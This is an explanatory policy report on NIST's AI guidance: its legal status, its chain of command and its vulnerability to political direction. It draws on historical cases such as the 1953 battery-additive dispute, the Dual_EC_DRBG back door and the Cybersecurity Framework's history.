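# NIST guidance on AI misuse and catastrophic risk: its legal status and its exposure to political direction

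## What NIST is, and what its guidance can and cannot require

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a scientific agency in the United States Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901, and it was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988. Its laboratories maintain the country's units of measurement, calibrate instruments and sell reference materials, which are samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their equipment. NIST also publishes guidance on managing the risks of computer systems and has recently extended that work to artificial intelligence.

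In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a general guide for organizations that build or use AI. In July 2024 and January 2025 it issued two drafts of NIST AI 800-1, which advises developers on misuse risk, the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause serious harm, for instance by building a weapon or attacking computer systems. NIST also houses a small center that tests advanced models. The center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

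NIST is not a regulator. It cannot license a model, inspect a developer, levy a fine or stop a release, and a company that ignores the AI RMF breaks no federal law. NIST's guidance still matters because it records what the US government regards as a dangerous model and what it thinks a careful developer should do, and legislatures, customers and courts can draw on it. People who study NIST disagree about whether its place in government gives the guidance more authority or makes it vulnerable to each new administration. That depends partly on who can change the guidance, and how.

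### The chain of command

Under the U.S. Code, NIST's director is the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Commerce, a cabinet member who appoints NIST's other officers and employees. Congress set no fixed term for the director and no limit on the grounds for removal, so a president can dismiss the director at will. By contrast, governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only for cause.

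The same part of the code contains NIST's general power to publish. The director may issue "bulletins for public distribution" when they contain information of value to the public. Congress attached no procedure to that power, so the director need not invite comments, hold a vote or give reasons to issue or withdraw a bulletin.

The present director is Arvind Raman, formerly dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Senate confirmed Raman on May 18, 2026, according to WBIW's *Raman confirmed as U.S. undersecretary of commerce for standards and technology* (2026), and NIST (2026) introduced Raman as its 18th director in early July. Two weeks later Chris Fall, the head of the testing center, resigned after three months in the post. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Raman became acting head. Raman, a presidential appointee, was then supervising the agency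 and running the unit that assesses dangerous models.

By November, the center had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The statute gives the director "general supervision" of NIST, and the director answers to the Secretary. Staff who report directly to the White House therefore bypass both of these Senate-confirmed officials. ABC News also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center is still issuing draft guidance, and NIST is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user.

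### What Congress told NIST to do about AI

NIST's AI mandate comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The relevant part, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, uses "shall" for NIST's duties, which no president or Secretary can lawfully cancel, and "may" for the director's powers, which the director's superiors can order the director not to use.

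Most of the duties are broad. NIST must advance standards and guidelines for AI, support standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias in training data, and take part in the work of standards organizations. The most specific duty concerns the risk framework. Congress gave the director two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework" in collaboration with public and private organizations, and told the director to update it "periodically". The framework has to:

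- provide standards, practices and procedures for developing trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks;
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, among them safety, security, privacy, transparency, robustness, fairness and bias;
- include case studies of organizations putting the framework into practice;
- align with international standards where appropriate, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practice;
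- avoid requiring anyone to use a particular technology product.

The "may" list contains nearly everything relevant to testing dangerous models. The director may support research on safety and robustness, including resistance to adversarial attacks, as well as auditing methods and safety benchmarks. Under a 2022 amendment, the director may also set up testbeds, which are controlled environments for finding out how systems fail. An administration could end all of this work without breaching this section.

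Congress set the topics the framework must cover and left the content to NIST. The framework must define fairness and bias, so an order to drop both terms would conflict with the statute, but an order to define them differently would not. The section does not mention misuse, weapons or catastrophic harm. It refers to attacks on AI systems but not to attacks that use them. Congress did not ask NIST to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer should treat a model differently, for instance by delaying its release. Nor did it say how much risk is acceptable, how often "periodically" is, or what NIST must do with the views of the organizations it consults.

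Congress has specified that the framework be voluntary, and this limits NIST too. A president could not make the AI RMF binding on private companies by having NIST rewrite it. Congress could change that, for some users or for all. A U.S. House of Representatives (2026) bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF when they use AI.

### The testing center has no statute of its own

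Section 278h-1 does not provide for a center that tests advanced models. The executive branch set one up in 2023, under President Biden, and MeriTalk traces how it survived the change of administration with a different name and mission. Changing the name and mission required no legislation. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick simply announced the change, as MacKenzie describes in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

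Congress has acknowledged the center when allocating money. According to Federal Budget IQ's summary, the explanatory statement that accompanied NIST's fiscal 2026 funding directs at least $55 million to AI research and measurement at NIST and up to $10 million to work through the center. Legislators use such statements to explain how they expect agencies to spend an appropriation. Agencies usually comply, but the statement is not part of the law's text and does not create an office.

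As of early December 2026, no enacted law appears to establish the center, though bills to do so have made some progress. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for one on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. A bill text from the Senate Commerce Committee would also establish the center by statute.

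No statute establishes the center or its responsibilities, which include managing voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and evaluating foreign models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that these responsibilities are "not currently codified", so the executive branch can add to them or cut them as it likes. NIST now includes among the center's functions guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a trade policy objective and has little to do with measurement. A statute would stop a Secretary from abolishing the center at will, but the same officials would go on directing it unless Congress also changed the chain of command.

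### Four kinds of instrument

The disputes over NIST's texts involve several kinds of official document, which differ greatly in legal force. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within its terms, including NIST and the president | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of each house to override a veto; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
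| Rule | The public, within the limits of the statute that authorizes it | The agency, usually after publishing a proposal, taking comments and giving reasons; Congress, by passing a law; a court |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, as far as statutes allow | The president or any successor, by signing another order; a court, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
| Guidance document | Nobody directly | The agency that issued it, on its own initiative or on instructions from above |

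The AI RMF and NIST AI 800-1 both belong in the bottom row, but NIST AI 800-1 is more exposed to political direction. Congress requires NIST to have a risk framework, so an administration can rewrite the AI RMF but cannot lawfully leave NIST without one. No section of NIST's statute calls for guidance on misuse, so an administration can revise NIST AI 800-1, leave it as a draft indefinitely or withdraw it.

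Legislation can also give NIST guidance legal force. Congress has made some NIST work binding on federal agencies, notably the computer security standards that the Secretary of Commerce prescribes for government systems. State legislatures have begun referring developers to the AI RMF in their own laws, a trend that Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* examines. When such a law doesn't specify a version of the framework, NIST gains some influence over what the law requires, and a later edit to the voluntary document may inadvertently change someone's legal position in that state.

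### How NIST differs from a consensus body

Most technical standards in the United States come from private organizations such as engineering societies, trade associations and specialist committees. In the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, Congress directed federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies instead of their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explains how to apply the law in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, last revised in 2016. The circular lists five attributes a body must have to qualify. NIST's work on the AI RMF has some of these attributes.

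Openness requires that interested parties have a meaningful chance to take part, without discrimination. NIST did well on this requirement. According to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST spent 18 months on the document and worked with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government. It held workshops, issued a request for information, circulated drafts and posted the responses on its website.

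Balance means that no single interest dominates the decision. In a document on outreach, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2021), which accredits standards developers, describes the historical test, under which no category of interest may hold more than a third of the seats on a body that deals with safety, or a majority on any other. NIST has no such seats, so companies, academics and campaigners may send comments in any proportion, and NIST's staff decide what to do with them.

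Due process covers notice, time to study drafts, access to other participants' objections, and a fair and impartial way of resolving conflicting views. NIST provided the first three for the AI RMF. But NIST itself resolves conflicting views about the draft it wrote.

OMB also requires an appeals process, so that a participant who thinks a consensus committee broke its own rules can get an impartial hearing outside the committee. NIST offers contributors to the AI RMF no such process. OMB defines consensus as general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. NIST has no test for consensus and doesn't have to show that the 240 organizations agreed with the result.

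NIST nevertheless calls the AI RMF "a consensus resource" and, on the page that invites people to take part in it, calls the process "consensus-driven". NIST consulted widely and in public, and it looked for wording that a wide range of organizations could use, so the description is fair in the everyday sense. But it is wrong in OMB's sense, since contributors neither vote nor appeal. Congress also distinguished the framework from consensus standards when it told NIST by statute to "incorporate voluntary consensus standards" into the framework. According to a notice on its website, NIST is now revising the AI RMF, and it can finish the revision without the agreement of anyone outside the government.

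Federal agencies can still use the AI RMF. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets agencies use other standards or write their own. The AI RMF is not really what OMB calls a "government-unique standard" either, because OMB reserves that term for standards the government develops for its own use, and NIST wrote the AI RMF for everyone.

The five attributes are also loosely defined, and outsiders may regard a private body that calls itself a consensus organization as a club of interested companies. *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* (Contreras, 2019) found that the attributes "lack a generally-accepted definition" and that organizations apply them in different ways. In one case, a testing company, NSS Labs, brought an antitrust suit against AMTSO, a standards group for anti-malware testing, and one of its principal members, the security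 firm Symantec. NSS Labs made the group's membership an issue in the case. The defendants invoked a 2004 statute that shields standards bodies from the strictest form of antitrust liability if they have the same five attributes. In June 2019 the Department of Justice urged the court not to dismiss the claims, because whether the group qualified was an open question of fact (Competition Policy International, 2019).

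### Two views of NIST's legitimacy

The case for NIST begins with that weakness of private bodies. Whoever sets the level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model is deciding what risks other people will run. Those people don't sit on standards committees, whose members are firms that can spare staff for years of meetings, and many of these firms sell the products in question. NIST has no dues-paying members and is overseen by elected officials. The president chooses its director, the Senate confirms the choice, and Congress sets its mandate and funding. The director must by law keep two congressional committees "fully and currently informed" of what NIST does. Anyone may comment on a draft when NIST opens one for comment, and journalists and campaigners can request NIST's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

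On this view, NIST's guidance is supposed to change when voters elect an administration with a different attitude to risk. It would be hard to defend letting officials disregard the election result, especially on a question as contested as how much danger a country should accept in exchange for a new technology. Government status also has practical advantages. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised the center's experts as a trusted resource for leading AI companies and credited the center with publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models.

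The case against NIST starts from the same chain of command, in which each official can instruct the one below without giving reasons. If a paragraph disappears from a draft, outside readers may be unable to tell whether the evidence changed or a political appointee disliked it. Once that has happened, they have reason to doubt the remaining paragraphs. Much of what NIST writes about misuse concerns factual questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen or whether a safeguard holds up under attack, and the answers do not depend on who wins an election. Developers need years to build safety practices around a document, and they have little reason to invest in one that the next administration may reverse.

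Critics can add that accountability is weak. Hardly anyone votes for a president because of the wording of a NIST draft, and Congress never mentioned misuse in the mandate. Public comment does not make up for this, because the agency that wrote the draft also judges the objections, and a contributor whose objection is rejected has nowhere to appeal. Critics can find some support even in the Budd letter, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of June 9, 2026, with a headline about the White House reining in the same testing unit.

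Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of sentences in NIST's documents. OMB draws a useful distinction in Circular A-119, where it advises agencies that measurement and testing standards, if "primarily empirical", ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards that rest on less objective factors. An election gives a president a good claim to decide risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will accept in return for a benefit, but no claim to decide what a model can do. A capability threshold involves both questions, because scientists can measure the ability but somebody has to decide where to set the threshold.

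### Four questions for each case

NIST has come under political pressure often enough to allow comparison between episodes, from a dispute over a battery additive in 1953 to the White House orders of 2026. These episodes can show NIST's political steerability, meaning how far, how fast and by what route elected officials and their appointees can change what it publishes. Four questions help assess this.

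1. Who ordered the change? An act of Congress, a presidential order, a Secretary's instruction and a decision by NIST's own scientists have very different claims to authority, even when they lead to the same edit.
2. How fast did it come? A revision that takes 18 months leaves time for objections and for second thoughts. One that takes effect on the day of its announcement leaves neither.
3. What changed? New words may alter only the label on a piece of work. New methods alter what testers look for and how they look. New thresholds alter which models call for stronger safeguards or a delayed release.
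4. Who could contest it? The possibilities run from a lawsuit or a formal appeal, through a congressional hearing or a published comment, to a resignation.

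## Two earlier disputes over NIST's independence: the 1953 battery additive and the 2013 random number standard

Before NIST wrote about AI, it went through two public crises over outside influence on its scientific work. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce forced out the agency's director after its laboratories found a commercial battery additive worthless. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and advises the government on codes, had secretly steered NIST into recommending a compromised method of generating random numbers.

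### The tests of AD-X2

In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a California businessman, began selling a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive dead car batteries. When a lead-acid battery is left discharged for a long time, hard crystals of lead sulfate grow on its plates and make it difficult to charge, and Ritchie claimed that his powder reversed this damage. Chemists at the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, found that AD-X2 was mostly a mixture of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt. The Bureau had been testing battery additives since 1919 and had never found one that helped.

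The Bureau tested products mainly for agencies with legal powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, and the Post Office, which could cut off a fraudulent seller's mail. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's own history, testing for regulators cost about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget.

A neglected battery often recovers if its owner cleans it, tops it up and charges it slowly, which the instructions on the packet said to do, so Ritchie's many satisfied customers didn't prove that the powder worked. To find out whether it added anything, the Bureau had to give similar batteries identical treatment with and without it. In 1952 the director, the physicist Allen Astin, agreed to run such a test using a procedure that Ritchie supplied and the Bureau's staff modified in talks with him.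 The staff put AD-X2 into half of the batteries at random, and only Astin had the key showing which ones. A panel that included Ritchie's people then inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and couldn't tell them apart. In July the Bureau reported that the additive had no beneficial effect.

Ritchie rejected the result because of a disagreement about topping up the batteries. His procedure called for replacing some acid with water whenever the acid became too dense. The powder makes the acid slightly denser, so the treated batteries might have received extra water, which would have made the comparison unfair. Astin thought he and Ritchie had agreed on a compromise a few days before the test, but nobody had put it in writing.

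In December the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Small Business, who supported Ritchie, publicized experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that seemed to show AD-X2 working. The Bureau's chemists checked eight of MIT's findings and could confirm only one, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles while charging. The difference was noticeable only in very dilute acid, like that in a nearly flat battery. Harold Weber, who led the MIT work, later told the committee that his results supported no definite conclusion about the product's commercial usefulness.

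### Weeks removes the director

President Eisenhower's Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, was a businessman who took office in early 1953 wanting to help small firms. On February 24 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, stopped Ritchie's mail. Weeks asked the postmaster general to rescind the order, and the postmaster general suspended it after three days. On March 4 Craig Sheaffer, the assistant secretary who supervised the Bureau, forbade it to give the public any information on battery additives. On March 24 Sheaffer told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation, the first time a Secretary had asked a director of the Bureau to resign.

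A week later, Weeks told the Senate committee that he was "not a man of science" but thought the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective", because it ignored "the play of the market place". He withdrew the Bureau's main circular on battery additives, and his department began requiring advance approval of new publication projects. The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated April 16, carries a cover notice that only the Department of Commerce may release it. As far as NIST's historian could determine, the department never lifted the ban on the circular.

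Weeks had one serious argument. He told the senators that if the Bureau made a mistake, a small firm would find itself facing "the vast power of the United States Government". The Bureau had no regulatory powers, but Ritchie's quarterly sales fell from $75,000 to $40,000 during 1951, after the circular came out. When the hearings resumed in June, Senator Homer Ferguson asked Astin whether the Bureau was in effect regulating products through the Post Office and the FTC. Astin answered that the Bureau found facts and other agencies did the regulating. That answer was incomplete, and it would be equally incomplete if NIST gave it today about its AI guidance.

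### How Astin got his job back

The columnist Drew Pearson reported Astin's removal on March 31 in the *Washington Post* and some 300 other newspapers. That same day, Enrico Fermi, the president of the American Physical Society, agreed to explore a response from the society, according to Joseph Martin in *Physics Today* (2025). History Today's *AD-X2* recounts that three days later, staff arriving at the Bureau found two dozen carnations at the gates, with a card in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. As many as 400 employees threatened to quit, and the associate director for ordnance warned that losing them would set back the country's guided missile program.

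Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but the Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. Bronk also sat on the Visiting Committee, a group of outside scientists that Congress had created to review the Bureau, and the committee backed his demand. On April 17, the day before Astin's resignation was due to take effect, Weeks agreed to keep him on during the examination. On August 21, Weeks announced that Astin would remain as director. Sheaffer resigned in September.

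The Academy's ten-member committee reported on October 30, more than two months after Astin's reinstatement. It called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent", found enough evidence to support the Bureau's view that AD-X2 was "without merit", and recommended that the Bureau not test it further.

Martin argues that the scientists won because they organized, not because their evidence was strong. The dates support this, as does the fact that Ritchie's company kept its customers and its mail service. The day before Weeks reinstated Astin, the postmaster general canceled the fraud order, citing conflicting scientific testimony and too little proof that Ritchie meant to deceive anyone. The FTC later brought its own case, but its hearing examiner found that customers' testimony offset the laboratory evidence, and the commission dismissed the complaint in 1956.

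The evidence still helped Astin. Before his removal, he had urged Weeks to have the Academy check the Bureau's work, which was a safe request because any competent laboratory could repeat its tests. The evidence also gave his allies in science and the press something solid to defend. He had little legal protection, since the director served at the pleasure of the president, as the director does now, and the civil service rules on dismissal did not cover the post. Modern scientific integrity policies came decades later. Weeks's decision would probably have stood if the press had ignored the story or if he had not needed the Academy and the missile engineers.

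Weeks failed to change the Bureau's finding, but the dispute helped to end its testing of commercial products. A second outside committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy and procedures on such testing. The Bureau eventually gave up the testing.

### A random number generator with a possible back door

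Encryption depends on secret keys, which computers make from random numbers so that nobody can guess them. Most software generates a long stream of random-looking numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a secret starting number. In 2006 NIST recommended four such procedures in a publication now known as SP 800-90A. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Adding a point Q to itself *n* times gives another point, written *n*Q. A computer can easily calculate *n*Q from *n* and Q, but on a large curve it can't feasibly work backwards from Q and *n*Q to find *n*. The standard contained two fixed points, P and Q. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

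1. It calculates *s*Q and outputs the point's horizontal coordinate, leaving off 16 bits.
2. It calculates *s*P and keeps that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose the points picked a number *d* and set P equal to *d*Q. An eavesdropper who sees one output can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and get a short list of candidates for the point *s*Q. Most eavesdroppers can't use this list, but one who knows *d* can multiply each candidate by it. Since *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, the right candidate gives the next secret number. The eavesdropper can identify the right candidate by checking against the next output, and can then predict everything the generator produces from that point on, including encryption keys.

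Readers of the standard can see P and Q but can't tell whether anyone knows *d*. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out the problem publicly in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing *d*, and NIST kept the generator in its standard for years afterwards.

The leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, added evidence of intent. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) describes news reports from September 2013 that revealed an NSA program costing $250 million a year. Its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial systems and influencing technical standards. The reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Specialists now commonly treat the back door as a fact, as the mathematician John D. Cook does in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026).

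In September 2013, within weeks of the news reports, NIST advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for public comment. It dropped the generator from a draft revision in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015, 21 months after the warning. Companies that had built the generator into their products had to replace it themselves.

### The 2014 review and NIST's new process

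In April 2014 NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, the successor to the committee that had backed Astin, to review the agency's work on cryptography. The committee recruited a panel of outside experts, who heard briefings in May and wrote individual reports in June (NIST 2014). It published its conclusions in July as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). According to NIST, the committee noted that the experts had found "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" behind the decision to include the algorithm despite known concerns about its security. The committee recommended that NIST involve academic and industry cryptographers more. It also wanted NIST "to independently develop the best cryptographic standards" (quoted in SecurityWeek).

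The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made NIST responsible for security standards for federal computer systems outside national security. It also required NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA, so that their standards would not conflict. NIST therefore could not stop consulting the NSA. It does not have to follow the NSA's advice, but it needs enough expertise of its own to recognize when that advice is bad. This may be hard for NIST's staff, because the NSA employs many cryptographers and keeps much of its knowledge secret.

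In March 2016, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment, NIST published NISTIR 7977, a statement of how it develops cryptographic standards. Nextgov's *NIST pledges 'global acceptability' in crypto standards* (2016) described it as part of an effort to rebuild trust. In the document, NIST stressed its need for up-to-date expertise and its commitment to working with outside researchers. These commitments make undue influence easier to notice, but NIST can rewrite the document because it is NIST's own publication. NIST promised at its release to review and update it at least every five years. NIST's document history (2016) lists only the original version.

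### The elliptic curve seeds

After 2013 many people also distrusted an older set of NIST standards. In 2000 NIST had adopted elliptic curves for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and these curves are now among the most widely used. Each curve comes from a "seed", an arbitrary number that a hash function scrambles to produce part of the curve's equation. The scrambling should stop anyone from designing a curve with a hidden flaw. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could in theory have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve that only the NSA knew how to break.

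The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made the seeds by hashing a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the exact words. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported their actual origin, which the company's researchers had found with its AI model, Claude. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone at the NSA had started from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

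Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the solution, rewrote the procedure independently and got the same seeds. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), he calculates how much choice the NSA could have had. One proposed method of planting a weak curve would have needed about 70 bits of freedom, or roughly a billion trillion possible seeds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any starting time in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had about 30 bits, or a billion possibilities. That rules out the proposed method and makes any deliberate back door much less plausible. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance for 16 candidates is meant to cover this.

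The NSA supplied material for both standards without properly explaining where it came from. The suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG was well founded, but the suspicion about the older curves now looks mistaken. People could not tell the two cases apart from the NSA's involvement alone. They needed evidence about each standard, which for the curves took more than 25 years to emerge.

### What outsiders can check

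In all three cases outsiders could check at least part of a technical claim. Another laboratory could repeat the battery tests, Shumow and Ferguson could work through the equations, and Valsorda could run the seed procedure on an ordinary computer. How much they could check depended on what the government had disclosed. Cryptographers could prove that a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG was possible, but they couldn't tell from the published standard whether anybody had the key.

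Outsiders can check some tests of AI models in the same way. If NIST reports that a model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, another team can recruit its own novices, give half of them the model and compare the results. The team needs access to the model and a full account of NIST's method. If either were secret, outsiders would be unable to check NIST's finding, just as cryptographers were unable to check how P and Q had been chosen. This problem is more pressing because the NSA has had a role in setting thresholds for AI models since 2026.

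A judgment about acceptable risk, by contrast, can't be proved wrong in a laboratory. Two teams could agree that a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 10 percent and still disagree about whether the developer should release it, because one team gives more weight to the possible deaths and the other to the benefits of wide access. Outsiders can check only whether the officials who chose the limit had the authority to choose it, gave their reasons and considered objections.

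## The Cybersecurity Framework under four administrations, 2013 to 2026

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of attacks on computer systems. NIST first published it in 2014, under President Obama, and organizations have kept using it through Trump's first term, Biden's presidency and Trump's second term. No president appears to have ordered NIST to delete or rewrite any of it. The AI RMF is also voluntary and has a similar layout, but in 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to revise it. Comparing the two documents may show what protects NIST's guidance from political direction.

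### An executive order and then a statute

In 2011 and 2012 Congress considered several bills to protect the computers that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, banks and pipelines. It passed none of them, and according to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued an executive order to fill the gap. In *Executive Order 13636*, signed on February 12, 2013, Obama told the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST lead the development of a cybersecurity framework. NIST had 240 days to publish a preliminary version and a year to finish. It had to hold an open public review, use voluntary consensus standards as far as possible, and consult infrastructure owners and other agencies, including the NSA. NIST published version 1.0 on February 12, 2014.

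News about the NSA's compromised random number generator broke in September 2013, a few weeks before the preliminary version of the framework was due. The framework gave the NSA much less opportunity for hidden influence than the generator did, because it lists outcomes for an organization to achieve and contains no unexplained constants.

Obama's order left open the possibility that agencies would base regulation on the voluntary framework. It told agencies that regulate infrastructure security to report whether they had the authority to do so, and to propose action if their existing rules were inadequate. Congress was more cautious in the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*, which became law on December 18. The act directed NIST to support, "on an ongoing basis", a set of voluntary, consensus-based standards led by industry. It barred NIST from requiring particular products or designs,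 and barred other agencies from using information that companies gave NIST for this work to regulate those companies. It also stated that it gives no agency regulatory authority.

The act protects NIST's work from future administrations less than Security Magazine suggested when it wrote that the act "cements" NIST's mission into law and limits their ability to alter it. Congress did not name the framework or authorize new money for it. It added the task to a list of things that the Secretary of Commerce "may" do through NIST, and LegiScan's *US SB1353* summarizes the act as permitting the work, although Congress's own auditors call it a requirement. The act says that NIST "shall" take certain steps, such as consulting industry, but only when it carries out the task. A president could therefore have the framework rewritten, provided that NIST followed these steps and kept it voluntary.

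### Trump makes the framework compulsory for agencies

On May 11, 2017, Trump signed *Executive Order 13800*, which required every federal agency head to start using the framework immediately. This made a guide written for private companies under Obama compulsory for the government. The White House promoted the change as an achievement that would hold agencies to the "same high standards" it recommended to industry. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order's proposals echoed those of the previous administration.

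Trump ordered agencies to use the framework "or any successor document". When NIST issued version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024, agencies had to switch to each new version without another order. NIST's staff under Biden could therefore change what Trump's order required. A future administration could change every agency's duties in the same way, by having NIST edit the framework.

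NIST has made little use of this power. Version 1.1 came four years after the original, and version 2.0 nearly six years after that. NIST (2024) explains in version 2.0 that it updates the document infrequently "to provide stability to its users". It keeps examples and references to other standards online, where it can change them more often. In version 2.0, the largest revision, NIST dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title, addressed the framework to organizations of every kind and added a section on how senior managers should oversee cybersecurity.

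### What the framework contains

The core of version 2.0 is a list of 106 results, called subcategories, that an organization might want to achieve. NIST sorts them into 22 categories and sorts the categories into six functions:

- Govern: set the organization's strategy, policies and responsibilities for cybersecurity.
- Identify: find out what equipment, data and suppliers the organization has, and what threatens them.
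- Protect: put safeguards in place, such as access controls, staff training and backups.
- Detect: watch for attacks and analyze anything suspicious.
- Respond: contain an attack and tell the people who need to know.
- Recover: restore normal operations.

An organization uses the list by writing a current profile of the results it already achieves and a target profile of the results it wants. It then plans work to close the gaps between the two. Groups of organizations with similar needs, such as firms in one industry, can share a community profile as a starting point.

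NIST also describes four tiers (partial, risk informed, repeatable and adaptive) that rate how rigorously an organization manages risk, from improvising case by case to adjusting continually as threats change. The tiers do not measure how safe an organization is, and one in the top tier might knowingly accept more risk than one in the bottom tier.

NIST never sets an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a hospital and a bookshop both worry about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One subcategory calls for statements of the organization's risk tolerance, and another calls for backups that it maintains and tests. The hospital decides it can lose no more than an hour of patient records, so it copies them constantly. The bookshop decides it can tolerate losing a week of sales data, so it copies them every Sunday. Both organizations have achieved the outcomes in both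 subcategories. If the hospital had also chosen a week, it would have been reckless and might have broken the law. The framework would have prompted it to consider its legal obligations and its patients' expectations, but NIST sets no limit on how much data it may lose.

Under Trump's 2017 order, NIST supplied the vocabulary, but officials elsewhere decided how much risk the government would bear. Each agency had to report the risks it had chosen to accept, including security holes it had left open. The Department of Homeland Security and OMB then judged whether those choices were good enough.

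### How many organizations use it

Nobody has a reliable count of the organizations that have adopted the framework. The most careful evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and was required by the 2014 act to study adoption. For *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), GAO examined records and interviewed officials at the nine agencies that work with the country's 16 infrastructure sectors. The agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three sectors, had taken first steps to do so in four and had done nothing to measure it in the other nine.

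Even the figures for those three sectors are limited. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 146 adopters among 264 water utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment. GAO gives the same number for the utilities that requested and received an assessment, so the figure may largely reflect willingness to take part. The Department of Defense found that about 95 percent of its contracts, excluding off-the-shelf purchases, contained a clause requiring a related set of NIST security controls. That figure does not measure whether contractors complied. For the government's own facilities, the evidence came from the reports Trump had ordered. By May 2018, OMB and the Department of Homeland Security had rated 71 of 96 agencies "at risk" or "high risk", partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework.

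In two surveys of private companies, most respondents reported using the framework. The Department of Energy polled 145 cybersecurity experts at 77 energy companies, and 71 percent of those who replied said they used it, most of them alongside the department's own model. In late 2019 the Department of Homeland Security surveyed small and medium-sized technology businesses, and 63 of the 100 that responded used the framework. Companies that answer a government survey about cybersecurity probably take the subject more seriously than companies that don't answer. GAO judged neither survey sufficient to establish adoption across a sector. The Department of Agriculture sent a similar request to about 350 representatives of food and farming organizations but got too few answers to be useful.

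NIST counted about 1.6 million downloads of the framework by October 2021, but people can download it without following its advice. Security vendors also publish adoption percentages, but they sell services based on the framework, so their figures alone are poor evidence.

Showing that the framework improves security is even harder. The water utilities that received assessments increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32 percent, but there was no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway.

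### Cybersecurity policy since January 2025

On January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144. The framework had never set minimum security practices, but the order required NIST to study common practices and, within 240 days, issue guidance identifying the minimum that any business should follow. Officials who write federal purchasing rules would then take steps to make government contractors comply.

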